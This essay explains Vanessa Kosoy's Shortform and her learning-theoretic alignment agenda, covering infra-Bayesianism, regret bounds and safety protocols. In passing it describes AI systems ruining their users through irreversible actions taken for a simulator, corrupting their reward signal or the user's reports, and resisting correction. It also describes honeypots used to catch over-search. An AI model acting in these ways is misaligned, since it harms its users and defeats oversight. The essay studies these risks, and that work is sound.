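# Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform as an open research notebook

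## What is Kosoy's Shortform, and how did she use it?

Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform is a web page where Kosoy, a mathematician, has posted short technical ideas, conjectures and opinions since 18 October 2019. Most are about AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what their users want. The page appears on LessWrong, a discussion site about human rationality and AI, and on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for alignment research. In many entries, she gives definitions and conjectures without full proofs, and readers reply underneath.

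Kosoy told the interviewer Will Petillo that she took a bachelor's degree in mathematics and then had a long career in software, mostly in computer vision, during which she ran her own startup. She first became interested in the field out of curiosity, after reading papers by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter, who had proposed mathematical models of general intelligence. She began to worry later, once she thought of values as a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) and of an agent as an optimizer of that function, because she could find no mathematical reason why the function should be one that humans would like. She began posting on LessWrong, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worked on alignment since before the deep learning boom, eventually offered to pay her. A grant from the Long-Term Future Fund later let her work full time.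 As of June 2025, she was research lead at CORAL, a group that works on her research programme; director of AI research at the nonprofit ALTER; and a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Israel.

She calls the programme the learning-theoretic agenda. It aims to find mathematical conditions under which a learning agent is provably safe and useful to its user. Kosoy uses "agent" to mean a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world it belongs to, and uses them to make long-term plans. The definition deliberately includes humans, because an AI that must learn a person's values needs a theory in which the person also has goals and beliefs. She starts from the classical theory of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and from AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent that considers every computable environment, and asks what they lack.

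Kosoy wants AI systems that are safe but also strong enough to defend people against dangerous AIs that others may build, so a program that is safe because it does nothing would not be enough. Such systems would have to model the world and plan better than humans do. She doubts that an AI trained to imitate humans would still behave well that far from its training data.

One objection to Kosoy's theory is that it is not about deep neural networks, which dominate AI in practice. In the interview with Petillo, she conceded that nobody can yet describe mathematically which hypotheses such networks learn, and said she hopes to fit an answer into her theory once someone finds it. She went ahead without one partly because future systems may use other algorithms, and partly because the question of what "aligned" means calls for the broadest possible setting. The second reason seems stronger, since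 any developer needs some answer to that question. Still, a guarantee for an idealised learner gives no assurance about a particular neural network until someone proves the connection. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) is the fullest statement of the programme. One LessWrong reviewer of that post called the approach underrated and asked what automated alignment researchers should work on, if not problems like hers.

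### The basic concepts

A handful of terms recur throughout the page. A newcomer to a town, who has to get to work every morning, can illustrate them.

A policy is a rule for what an agent does after each possible history of actions and observations, such as "take the bus, but cycle for a week after two late buses." A prior is the set of weights an agent gives to hypotheses about its environment before it observes anything, as when the newcomer assumes on the first morning that the buses are probably punctual. A regret bound is a proven limit on how much worse a learning agent does than one that knew the right hypothesis from the start. For the newcomer, it would be a guarantee of losing no more than, say, five hours in the first year compared with a lifelong resident. In the realizable setting, one of the agent's hypotheses describes the environment exactly, as when one of the several timetables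 the newcomer holds is the true one.

Let V(π, μ) be the total reward that policy π earns in environment μ, with each step discounted by a factor γ and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The regret of π in μ is the highest V that any policy could reach in μ, minus V(π, μ). The Bayesian regret is the average of this regret over the prior. A prior is learnable if some choice of policies makes the Bayesian regret approach zero as γ approaches 1, where the agent becomes so patient that the time it spends learning stops mattering.

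A trap is an action that causes irreversible long-term loss. Traps prevent learnability, as an example with two buttons shows. In one environment, the left button gives a reward of 1 at every step and the right button gives 0. In the other, the rewards are swapped. The prior assigns each environment a probability of one half. If the agent can switch buttons after seeing the first reward, it loses at most one step's reward, and its expected regret of (1 − γ)/2 vanishes as the discount factor γ approaches 1. If the first press is final, every policy has an expected regret of 1/2 for any value of γ.

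In an early entry, Kosoy described traps as central to AI risk. An AI that attacks its user, corrupts its own reward signal or damages itself through self-modification has fallen into a trap. The natural fallback is to require only that the agent do as well as possible on average over its prior. She noted that even this is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general, and she left open which workable approximations would be the right ones.

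Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty to which no single probability is assigned. For example, the newcomer has no idea how likely a bus strike is and doesn't put a number on it. Infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's alternative to ordinary Bayesian reasoning, starts from this kind of uncertainty. Quantilization, which recurs in her proposals for safe AI, means choosing at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted baseline's options instead of taking the best-scoring one. The newcomer lists a hundred routes that a sensible neighbour might take and picks at random among the ten fastest, because the route that is fastest on paper may be the one across the pond.

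### Entries and master posts

A shortform, which the sites now also call "quick takes", is a permanent post whose owner uses the comment section as a notebook. According to the notice on Emrik's quick-takes page on the related Effective Altruism Forum, only the owner can create top-level comments, and the comments also appear in site-wide lists. Anyone may reply. An April 2025 copy of Kosoy's page has 231 comments.

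A thread of that size is hard to search by subject. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy argued that text meant to convey information should suit readers who skim: "Time is expensive, words are cheap." The nearest thing to an index on her page is the "master post", a top-level comment on one subject, to which she replies with later entries on that subject. She opened the first in 2020 and the fifth in 2025.

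| Theme | Master post | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesianism | 2020 | How should an agent learn when none of its hypotheses is exactly true? |
| Alignment protocols | 2021 | What procedure would make a powerful AI safe for its user? |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | 2022 | How can an agent reason about a universe that contains it? |
| Metacognitive agents | 2023 | How can an agent learn from its own computations? |
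| Selection theorems | 2025 | Why would powerful systems turn out to be agents at all? |
| Populations of players | none | What happens when many learners play games against one another? |
| Social choice | none | How should one combine the preferences of several people? |
| Consciousness | none | Can a theory of agents say anything about experience? |
| Research norms | none | How should researchers write, publish and share ideas? |

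Kosoy sometimes opened a master post after publishing an article on the same subject. She published the long article on infra-Bayesian physicalism in November 2021, before opening its master post, and the entries under that post extend and repair the article. One proposes a modified framework that drops an assumption of the original. The 2025 master post on selection theorems, by contrast, links back to two earlier entries that she had written separately. People have continued to use the page as a reference. For example, a January 2026 call for applicants to her mentorship at PIBBSS, a research fellowship programme, linked to Kosoy's Shortform.

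### Revising in public

In March 2021 Kosoy compared four ways to amplify a human imitator, an AI that predicts what a person would do. Plain imitation yields human-level answers at best. To exceed that level, a designer can have the AI predict what a person would do under better working conditions than any real person has. Kosoy weighed the power of each method against its safety.

One arrangement is to predict what the user would write after thinking about a problem for a very long time. Kosoy considered this powerful but dangerous, because the predicted future might contain a hostile AI, and an accurate prediction would then reproduce whatever that AI wanted the reader to see. Another arrangement has the simulated user repeat the same short working period, each time with only the written notes from the previous round. She also considered many copies of the user working in parallel, which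 looks attractive because extra copies add labour without pushing the prediction further into the future.

Kosoy at first claimed that the parallel copies were safe, but later withdrew the claim. When Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, suggested that she turn the entry into a full post, she pointed him to the retraction. She was understandably reluctant, since the entry compared trade-offs and she no longer believed what she had written about one side. Anyone citing the Shortform has to allow for such changes, because Kosoy may have edited an entry after people replied to it, and a reply may praise a claim she has since withdrawn.

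Readers have also found errors. In the 2025 entry on selection theorems, Kosoy argued that a system with locally maximal influence over the world behaves like a von Neumann–Morgenstern decision-maker, one that maximises the expected value of some utility function. A reader objected that the argument needs exposed points, but an extreme point need not be exposed. The probability distributions over outcomes that a system could bring about form a convex shape. An extreme point of the shape is one that does not lie between two others. An exposed point is the unique best point under some utility function. On the outline of a running track, for instance, the four points where a straight meets a curve are extreme, but any utility function that ranks such a point highest ranks the whole straight equally high.

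So a system could be at an extreme point without being the unique choice of any utility maximiser. Kosoy agreed, said she had been "sloppy", and now claimed only that decision-makers of this kind can approximate the system arbitrarily well. This weaker claim clearly holds for the running track, because the points just around the bend are all exposed. The correction weakened the result only slightly, and it came in a comment thread, before any journal referee was involved.

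### Why not publish in journals?

In April 2020, Kosoy argued that it is very hard to publish academic work that lies more than one conceptual step from the current paradigm, especially when the steps belong to different fields. Her example was a paper that uses computational learning theory to solve a problem in metaphysics, then uses the new metaphysics to interpret quantum mechanics. Physicists would not see the point of the first half, and computer scientists would have no interest in the second. Splitting the paper does not help much, because the referees of the second half will not know the first. The author has to publish the first step and wait until the field accepts it before publishing the next.

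A reader called Dagon was not convinced that the waiting was necessary. He asked for more detail on how Kosoy thought publication, acceptance and truth were related. He also suggested that an author could publish the smaller departure while exploring its implications in other journals or research agendas.

Kosoy's later record looks much like what Dagon suggested. The posts she lists include announcements of two papers, on linear infra-Bayesian bandits (May 2024) and infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory (April 2025). In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Each paper takes an established topic in learning theory and changes only how the learner represents uncertainty. Her physicalism work, which is several steps further from established topics, appeared on LessWrong. This record is consistent with her diagnosis, since the papers stay within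 the single step she thought referees would tolerate. It also suggests that the forum let her carry on with the later steps in the meantime.

### From Turing reinforcement learning to metacognitive agents

Turing reinforcement learning began as a few remarks on the page and became a lasting part of Kosoy's agenda. A standard reinforcement learner learns only from what its environment shows it, and the theory doesn't account for what a person does when thinking a problem through. Kosoy proposed giving the learner an external computer, so that some of its actions would run programs and some of its observations would be the results. She chose the name because the learner is "plugged" into a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

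Kosoy used her Shortform to make sense of a suggestion by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, that an agent can learn a great deal about a situation by reasoning before encountering it. Suppose that a true hypothesis involves the output of a short but slow program. Because the hypothesis is simple, the agent's prior gives it a fairly high weight, and the agent can learn it from a few observations. The hypothesis is harder to use, because the program finishes long after the agent needs the answer. Now suppose that a much longer program computes the same function quickly. A hypothesis built on this program would be useful at once, but its initial weight is tiny, so the agent would need a great many observations to learn it from observation alone.

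The agent can get around this by running both programs on the computer when it is idle. Once it has gathered evidence that they agree, it can use the fast one in place of the slow one. Similarly, a child might first work out seven eights by repeated addition and later rely on a memorised table. The table is longer than the rule for repeated addition but faster to use, and the child can check one against the other before anyone needs an answer.

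In the 2023 agenda, this line of thought became the theory of metacognitive agents. By the time Petillo interviewed her, Kosoy was listing it with infra-Bayesianism and physicalism as an ingredient missing from classical theory. The newer version divides the agent into a core, which learns, and an envelope, the computing machinery around it. The core has one interface with the envelope and another with the outside world. In a later entry, she warned that this is more than a change of labels, because if both the core and the envelope count as the inside of the agent, regret bounds for the whole do not follow easily from the ordinary infra-Bayesian ones.

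## Why did Kosoy give up pure Bayesianism, and what did she put in its place?

A Bayesian agent can rely on its learning only if its prior gives some weight to the truth. This condition is hard to meet for an agent inside the world it studies, because that world also contains other agents as capable as itself. If two players each try to predict the other by simulation, each simulation has to include the other player's simulation, so neither player ever finishes.

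Kosoy had suggested a way round this in an earlier post, *Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes-Savage agents*. An agent that cannot simulate an equally powerful agent may still notice facts about how the other behaves, for instance that it never makes the same move three times in a row. She called a hypothesis built from such facts an incomplete model, which constrains what can happen without giving a probability for everything. On the Shortform she first called the resulting approach quasi-Bayesianism, and it became infra-Bayesianism when she developed it with Alexander Appel. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she discussed how the theory handles a world too complex for the agent's hypotheses and an environment that simulates the agent and rewards it for what it would do.

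### The betting argument

In March 2020 Kosoy argued against pure Bayesianism with a Dutch book, a series of bets that someone accepts and is bound to lose. Bayesians themselves use Dutch books to argue that beliefs should obey the laws of probability. Her Dutch book is against a Bayesian called Alice, who never needs to randomise because some deterministic policy is always optimal for her prior. Alice also accepts any bet if she may choose her side, because at least one side has a non-negative expected value.

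Omega, who knows more than Alice and can predict her, offers her only bets on which she will choose the wrong side, so she loses every bet. Kosoy argued that even if Alice suspects Omega is cheating her, nothing in the Bayesian paradigm justifies turning the bets down.

Dagon replied that Bayesians have two defences. They can randomise, which is the game-theoretic strategy against an opponent who predicts them, and they can treat the offer of a bet as evidence that the other party expects to win.

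Kosoy's entry had already dealt with randomisation. In one game, Alice calls heads or tails, and loses 1 if Omega has predicted her call but wins 1 otherwise. In equilibrium, both choose at random with equal odds. If Alice believes that Omega guesses at random, always calling heads and tossing a fair coin both have an expected value of zero, so Bayesian reasoning permits either. But if Omega can actually predict her, she loses every round by always calling heads. Maximin requires her to toss the coin, because it is the only policy whose worst-case expected value is zero.

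Dagon's point about evidence is harder to dismiss. "I lose whichever side I take" is a simple hypothesis, and a Bayesian who gave it some weight at the start would soon stop betting. The rule that one side of every bet is worth taking assumes that the outcome does not depend on Alice's choice, and she could drop that assumption. So the story as told does not defeat every Bayesian. But a Bayesian hypothesis has to assign probabilities to everything Alice will observe, including whatever else Omega does. To use the regularity she has noticed, Alice must attach it to a complete account of the rest of the world, and every such account she can come up with may be false. Kosoy wanted an agent that could learn the regularity without a complete account.

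### Credal sets and maximin

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions, where "convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members. The idea is much older than Kosoy's work. According to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), Levi named credal sets and Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around them.

If C is a credal set and f is a payoff, the agent can work out the lowest expected payoff that C allows:

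E_C[f] = min over μ in C of E_μ[f]

For a whole policy, the maximin rule uses the total reward V(π, μ) defined earlier:

choose π to maximise (min over μ in C of V(π, μ))

In the example of the newcomer and the bus strike, the bus takes 20 minutes on a normal day and 70 during a strike, and cycling always takes 40. Suppose the newcomer knows only that the chance of a strike is between 10% and 50%. The expected bus journey is then between 25 and 45 minutes. A newcomer who follows maximin compares the worst of these, 45 minutes, with 40 and cycles. A Bayesian who settled on a 30% chance would expect 35 minutes and take the bus.

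The same rule gives Alice a reason to decline a bet. Suppose she can stake 1 at even odds on or against an event whose probability could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. Betting on the event has a worst-case expected value of −0.2, and betting against it has one of −0.4. Declining is worth 0, so she declines. In effect, a credal set gives her separate buying and selling prices, and she need not trade at a price between them.

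Maximin can be less pessimistic than it looks, because a learning agent has many credal sets as hypotheses, some much narrower than others. Kosoy requires the agent's reward to approach at least the maximin value of any of these sets that contains the real environment. If several sets contain it, the agent gets the best of their guarantees. For a newcomer who eventually learns that the chance of a strike is at most 20%, the worst case by bus is 30 minutes, so the newcomer takes the bus instead of cycling.

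Kosoy's bandit example of March 2020 shows what this adds. A slot machine has a dial that turns to any setting from 0 to 1, and a curve gives the average payout at each setting. If the player knows that the curve is a polynomial of degree at most d, they can estimate the curve accurately by trying d + 1 settings, each often enough to average out the noise. If the player knows nothing about the curve, it may have a narrow spike between any two settings already tried, so no method can guarantee finding the best one.

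Between these extremes, the player may know only that the curve lies above some polynomial. The curve can be arbitrarily jagged, so a Bayesian who considers only polynomials may have no true hypothesis. The quasi-Bayesian's hypothesis for a polynomial p is "the payout is at least p(x) at every setting x." The worst case is a payout of exactly p(x), so the maximin choice is the setting where p peaks.

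Suppose p(x) = 0.7 − (x − 0.4)², and the real reward curve follows p except for a spike at x = 0.83, where the reward is 0.95. The agent can learn to get at least 0.7, the maximum of p. It isn't guaranteed to find the spike, because nothing it knows indicates where the spike is. One way to learn is to try the setting with the highest guaranteed reward under any remaining hypothesis, and to discard a hypothesis once the measured rewards fall clearly below what it guarantees. Until that happens, the agent is getting at least about as much reward as the hypothesis guarantees.

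### Counterfactual mugging

Kosoy had found another use for incomplete models in October 2019, in a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for 100. On heads, it gives the agent 10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that has just seen tails gains nothing by paying. Yet an agent that always pays makes 4,950 a round on average, while one that always refuses makes nothing.

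Kosoy turned the repeated puzzle into a game against Murphy, the imaginary opponent who resolves every uncertainty in the way worst for the agent:

1. Murphy guesses whether the agent's policy is to pay or to refuse. The agent does not see the guess.
2. The coin falls. On heads, the agent gets 10,000 if the guess was "pays" and nothing if it was "refuses."
3. On tails, the agent pays or refuses, which tests the guess. If the guess was right, the round ends normally. If it was wrong, the agent receives an unlimited reward, known as Nirvana.

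| Agent's policy | Murphy guesses "pays" | Murphy guesses "refuses" | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950 | Unlimited | 4,950 |
| Refuse | Unlimited | 0 | 0 |

Murphy always avoids Nirvana, so he guesses correctly. The agent can therefore choose as though its policy determined the prediction, and under maximin it pays. Nirvana's reward need not be infinite. If the agent pays, a wrong guess gives it nothing on heads and Nirvana on tails, so Murphy does better by guessing correctly whenever Nirvana is worth more than 9,900.

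Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, objected that this changes the problem, since the original puzzle has no Murphy and no unlimited reward. Kosoy replied that an incomplete hypothesis states a property of the environment, and that an agent that learns a true property earns at least its maximin value. The property here is that every wrong prediction that comes to a test earns Nirvana. This is true of an accurate Omega, which never predicts wrongly and so never has to grant Nirvana. Kosoy changed how the agent represents the puzzle, but not the payoffs it receives. Her reply seems adequate for the repeated version, where the agent has time to learn.

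The method fails in a variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The small box holds 1,000. The large one holds 1,000,000 if Omega predicts that the agent would leave the small one behind on seeing the large one full. Murphy can guess that the agent would take both, which leaves the large box empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so it cannot prove the guess wrong and reach Nirvana. Even an agent that would have left the small box is guaranteed only 1,000. The method works again if Omega fills the large box by mistake one time in a hundred, because the agent then has a chance to prove the guess wrong. Kosoy and Appel called the condition that rules out the bad case pseudocausality. It requires, roughly, that the agent's payoff not depend on what it would do in situations that have no chance of arising.

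### The 2020 sequence

In 2020, Kosoy and Appel set out the full theory in the infra-Bayesianism sequence, a series of LessWrong posts. One of its main results is a rule for updating on observations that keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its original plan. Ordinary updating fails to do this in counterfactual mugging. Once the agent sees tails, it discards the heads branch, compares losing 100 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay.

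The sequence replaces each probability distribution in the set with an "a-measure," a pair (m, b), where m is like a probability distribution except that its total need not be 1, and b is a fixed offset. The value of a payoff f is the lowest m(f) + b in the set. After an observation, the agent keeps the part of m that agrees with it and adds to b the expected payoff from the rest.

In the mugging, after the coin lands tails, the a-measure for the guess "pays" has a weight of ½ on tails and an offset of ½ × 10,000 = 5,000 from the heads branch. The a-measure for "refuses" has the same weight and an offset of 0. If Murphy guessed right, paying is therefore worth 5,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950, and refusing is worth 0. The agent still pays after seeing tails because the offset preserves what its policy would have earned on heads.

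### Is maximin the right rule?

In 2020 Kosoy also used offsets to defend maximin more generally. Suppose a designer wants the agent's policy π to earn a reward V(π, μ) of at least g(μ) in each environment μ, where g(μ) is between 0 and 1. If each μ has an offset of 1 − g(μ), the worst case of V(π, μ) plus the offset is at least 1 exactly when the policy meets every target. The target could be the reward of a fixed policy that the agent has to match, or the best achievable reward minus an allowance. The second choice makes the rival rule of minimising the worst regret a special case of maximin. Kosoy acknowledged that a framework able to express almost any demand rules out very little by itself. The substance has to come from proofs about which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn, and how quickly.

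Another rival rule mixes optimism with pessimism by scoring an option as t times its best case plus (1 − t) times its worst case, for some t between 0 and 1. With t = ½, the newcomer scores the bus at (25 + 45)/2 = 35 minutes and takes it. In 2021 Kosoy argued that this rule, too, reduces to maximin. In a one-step example of such a reduction, the newcomer chooses a vehicle and also names a strike probability from the allowed range. The named value applies with probability t, and otherwise Murphy chooses the value. Applying maximin to this enlarged game leads to the same choice of vehicle as the mixed rule.

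The reduction reproduces maximin's choices but not its guarantee. Real strikes do not follow the probability the newcomer names, and the bus can still take 45 minutes on average. Anyone who accepts maximin for its guarantee therefore has a reason to set t to zero.

In 2024 Kosoy posed the more general open problem of which decision rules are learnable. As with priors, a rule is learnable if some choice of policies comes arbitrarily close to its optimum as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Here, though, the same policies must do so under every hypothesis in a class, because the agent starts without knowing which one holds. Maximin is learnable for some natural classes, and so are its mixtures with optimism. Kosoy asked whether any essentially different rule is learnable too. If none is, learnability would nearly single out maximin.

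In her January 2025 argument from influence, Kosoy asks what kind of decision-maker a highly influential system must resemble. A reader, harfe, corrected the argument's treatment of extreme and exposed points, and the corrected version still supports expected-utility maximisation as an approximation. But the geometry alone does not favour maximin once credal sets replace single distributions. Suppose a system can make the probability of some event lie either between 0.4 and 0.5 or between 0.3 and 0.9, or can mix the two options. Both options are extreme points. A maximin agent prefers the first whether it wants the event, since the lowest probability is 0.4 rather than 0.3, or wants to prevent it, since the highest is 0.5 rather than 0.9. An agent that weighs the best and worst cases equally picks the second if it wants the event. The argument would need a further assumption to rule that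 agent out.

### From the sequence to regret bounds

The later papers give bounds on how fast such agents learn. In May 2024 Kosoy announced "Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits," her work on the setting of *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). Each option, or arm, has an unknown credal set instead of the usual unknown distribution, and an adversary may pick any distribution from that set on every round. Regret is the shortfall from the maximin value. The paper gives an algorithm, IUCB, with upper bounds on its regret for many natural cases. It also gives lower bounds showing that the parameters in the upper bounds are in some sense necessary.

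The bounds are not always the best possible. In one special case, the paper's theorem limits total regret after N rounds to about D²√N, where D is the dimension of the problem, while earlier work had achieved D√N. With D = 10 and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the average regret per round is 0.1 instead of 0.01. Both averages shrink to zero as N grows, so the agent still learns. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* left open when IUCB or another low-regret algorithm can run efficiently, and proposed an extension to reinforcement learning in which each action leads to a credal set of next states.

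The paper Kosoy announced in April 2025 as "Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory" covers a much wider range of problems, including reinforcement learning with finitely many states. Its upper and lower bounds do not match, but they determine which problems allow regret to grow more slowly than N by a factor of some fixed power of N. It improves on the best known bounds for linear bandits and finite-state reinforcement learning with credal sets, but does not address computational efficiency.

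Others have since built agents of this kind. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses a-measures, including their offsets, to plan in a finite setting, and reports the result stated in its title. An agent that plans for the worst case should do better there than a classical learner, so the result is better evidence that the theory can be implemented than that maximin is the right standard.

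Efficiency remains the harder practical question, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* addressed it in October 2026. A related field, smoothed online learning, already has efficient methods for facing an adversary whose choices are restricted to a credal set, provided the learner has a subroutine that can optimise over its hypotheses. However, the learner in that field knows the credal set in advance, while an infra-Bayesian agent has to discover it.

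## How did she propose to make an AI safe for its user?

A regret bound limits how far an agent falls short of its goal, but it doesn't ensure that the goal matches the user's, and it usually fails where there are traps. To address these problems, some of Kosoy's protocols use what the user already knows to restrict the AI. Others have the AI work out what the user wants by treating the user as an agent with goals.

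### Asking before acting

In October 2019 Kosoy described Dialogic Reinforcement Learning, in which an AI learns its goal by questioning its user. It asks each question in a formal language and explains it in ordinary words. Its prior must allow for "corrupt" states, in which someone has manipulated the user or tampered with the input, making the answers unreliable evidence. In a later variant, one question means, roughly, "Are all my assumptions wrong, so that I should shut down?" If the AI thinks it likely enough that an uncorrupted user would ever answer yes, it shuts down at once.

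Kosoy drew on this work in a disagreement with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who calls an AI aligned if it is trying to help its user, even if it makes mistakes. She objected that an AI can be superhuman at some things and poor at others, so a well-meant mistake could be a brilliant and catastrophic plan.

In her example of a malign hypothesis, an AI called Alpha comes to believe that it lives in a simulation run by another agent, Beta. The simulation matches the real Earth until a chosen moment, when Alpha's belief leads it to do something irreversible that benefits Beta and ruins the user. It is unclear whether Alpha meant well, so Kosoy preferred criteria about what an AI does. One of these, her "dangerousness" bound, would guarantee that the AI avoids catastrophic mistakes, but not that it is good at anything.

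### The Hippocratic principle

In March 2021 she proposed a related criterion, the Hippocratic principle. By the user's own beliefs, running the AI must not make things worse in expectation than letting the user carry on alone. Someone who has such an AI can either run it or keep looking for a better design, and by their own lights running it is at least as good. The formal version is:

for every T: E_{υ∼ζ} [ ( E_{user,υ}[V_υ(T)] − E_{AI,υ}[V_υ(T)] )₊ ] ≤ ε

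Here υ is a possible universe and ζ is the AI's prior over universes. V_υ(T) is how good the user would judge the situation to be at a stopping point T. The first inner expectation is taken assuming the user acts alone, and the second assuming the AI is in charge but may hand control back at any time. (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and ε is a small allowance.

The formula is stricter than the sentence it formalises. Suppose two universes are equally likely, and the user alone would reach a value of 0.5 in both, while the AI would reach 0.9 in one and 0.4 in the other. The AI raises the value by 0.15 on average, but the left side of the formula is ½ × 0.1 = 0.05, because a gain in one universe does not offset a loss in another. The AI passes only if ε is at least 0.05.

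### Many small steps

An AI could satisfy the principle by always leaving the work to the user. Kosoy proposed a protocol for doing better, called Hippocratic timeline-driven learning. The user keeps reporting a timeline, which gives the probability of having succeeded or failed by each future date if the user continues alone. The AI learns how the user tends to act, then quantilizes, using the user's behaviour as the baseline and the reported chance of success as the score. A corrupted report counts as a failure of the task.

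Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, illustrated this with a user who reports a 99% chance of success. The user might eat a cannabis brownie, which would make them more optimistic but less likely to succeed. If they are well calibrated and know what the brownie does, the probability that they eat it is at most 1%. The AI draws five samples from its model of what the user might do and picks the one it expects to produce the most optimistic report. It will pick the brownie whenever it is among the samples, so the probability of corruption rises to at most 5%. The rest of the time, the AI probably does something better than the user would have done. In general, if the user's own behaviour leads to corruption with probability c and the AI picks from the best-scoring fraction q, the probability of corruption is at most c/q.

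Byrnes later added that his summary was not entirely right and linked to a better version. He also walked through the protocol in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. Kosoy replied to the original summary that people mostly want an AI's help with tasks at which they expect to fail. If the user has a 90% chance of failing, the limit for the best of five is 5 × 90%, which exceeds 100% and so sets no limit. Most of the futures in which the user reports success might then be corrupted.

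This is why the protocol needs the timeline. A user may expect to fail eventually but not soon. Suppose the chance of failing this week is 0.1%. If the AI chooses only this week's actions from five samples and then returns to the user's usual behaviour, the probability of corruption is at most 0.5%. If the week's work raises the chance of success from 10% to 12%, the overall chance is at least 0.995 × 12%, or about 11.9%. The AI can repeat this the next week, as long as the user still does not expect to fail soon. The risks accumulate, and a hundred such weeks could bring the total to nearly 40%, so progress must be fast enough to justify them.

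All this assumes that the AI has a good model of the user. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2025) shows that keeping a powerful learner close to a Bayesian prediction of a trusted person's behaviour is not a reliable way to control it, and offers some supporting evidence from training a language model. That constraint differs from quantilization, but a similar worry applies. If the user would do something disastrous one time in a million and the model puts the chance at 1%, choosing the best of five samples could raise the AI's chance of doing it to about 5%. Kosoy's AI can hand control back when it is unsure what the user would do, which should help.

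Charlie Steiner, a reader, objected that an AI may need to do things that people misjudge. Many of the best moves in chess look bad to humans, or look good for the wrong reasons. He also feared that an AI with a strange long-term goal would reach it through steps that each looked harmless.

Kosoy answered that a user can trust a move without understanding it, for example by knowing that it came from an exhaustive search. She also said that each step aims only at the user's assessment at the end of that step, so the steps do not lead toward a hidden goal. Steiner accepted that he had misread the protocol, but noted that it relies heavily on the user's estimates. That seems right, and Kosoy had conceded a related drawback. In chess, her AI would find positions that the user recognises as good but would need luck to reach. It would play much better than the user but worse than an AI that simply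 tried to win, so it might lose to an unconstrained rival.

She also sketched a protocol for designers who would rather not have the AI model people at all. The AI designs a tool, such as a nanoscale machine, and people decide how to use it. The designers set a performance target, and the AI gradually selects more strongly from its baseline until it meets it. The protocol is safe only if doing the job as intended is easier than cheating or attacking. To test this assumption, the designers can plant honeypots, which are harmless forbidden prizes that are harder to reach than the intended solution but easier than a real attack. If the AI takes one, they know it has been searching too hard.

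### Is corrigibility well defined?

Corrigibility usually means that an AI does not resist modification by its designers, who want this property in case they have made mistakes. But Kosoy asked why a mistake that ruins an AI's alignment would leave its corrigibility intact. She concluded that the concept is well posed only once someone specifies which flaws the AI may have. If corrigibility must survive every possible flaw, it is as hard to achieve as alignment.

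A reader suggested that people who want corrigibility may know how to specify a few simple properties before they know what full alignment requires. They could then study an unaligned AI of slightly less than human ability while they worked out the rest. Kosoy doubted that this was the motive at MIRI, which introduced the concept of corrigibility and didn't expect such a period of study. The reader's point still has some merit, because a simple property could be easier to get right than a complete set of values. But it also supports Kosoy's demand, because the designer would be relying on that property having no flaws.

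The Hippocratic principle explicitly assumes that the AI has reliable, though possibly incomplete, information about the user's behaviour and preferences. To resist an upgrade, the AI would need a strategy that stays close to what the user might do and ends in a favourable report from the user. Kosoy thought such a strategy unlikely to exist.

### When does behaviour have a goal?

An AI that knew what its user valued would not have to stay so close to the user's habits. But to learn those values from behaviour, it needs a way to tell which behaviour has a goal and what the goal is. Every behaviour is optimal for a reward function that rewards exactly that behaviour, so being optimal for some reward function is not enough to show that a behaviour has a goal.

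Kosoy's answer in 2020 was a measure of goal-directed intelligence. A policy π has intelligence of at least g if there are a prior ζ and a utility function U such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

K(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g

The K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, and D_KL measures how far ζ departs from ζ₀. So a policy is intelligent if the goal and beliefs that explain it are much simpler than any program that could perform as well.

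Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe the goal of winning at chess, and the shortest program that plays as well as a certain engine is 50,000 bits long. Ignoring the bits needed to describe the prior, the engine's intelligence is at least 49,000.

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, asked about reward functions that give a reward only if the agent has so far done exactly what a given policy would do. With a few extra lines of code, any policy then counts as a reward maximiser. Kosoy replied that such a function has to contain the policy, so it is about as complex as the policy itself. If a list of arbitrary moves takes 50,000 bits to write down, the goal "make these moves" also takes about 50,000 bits, and g is about 0.

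The fifth problem she listed after the definition was a conjecture that intelligent agents have well-defined priors and utility functions. In the formal version, if a policy is highly intelligent under two explanations, any policy that is optimal under one must be nearly optimal under the other. She presented this as a challenge to the researcher Stuart Armstrong's thesis that nobody can deduce preferences from behaviour alone. She later admitted that the formal version was probably false. The informal idea may still hold, but a protocol that infers people's values needs some version of it to be true.

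### A universe without a privileged viewpoint

Kosoy took the rest of the machinery from infra-Bayesian physicalism, which she developed with Appel. An ordinary learning agent describes the world in terms of its own actions and observations, which makes some absurd hypotheses look simple. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives the example of an agent that takes seriously the idea that a constant of physics will double if every pixel in its camera turns the same colour. The idea is simple for this agent because it can refer to its pixels directly. A physicalist agent would need a very long description to specify the pixels in terms of fundamental physics, so it gives the idea almost no weight. The same flaw can make malign hypotheses about simulations look simple, because they too can give the agent's inputs a special place in the universe.

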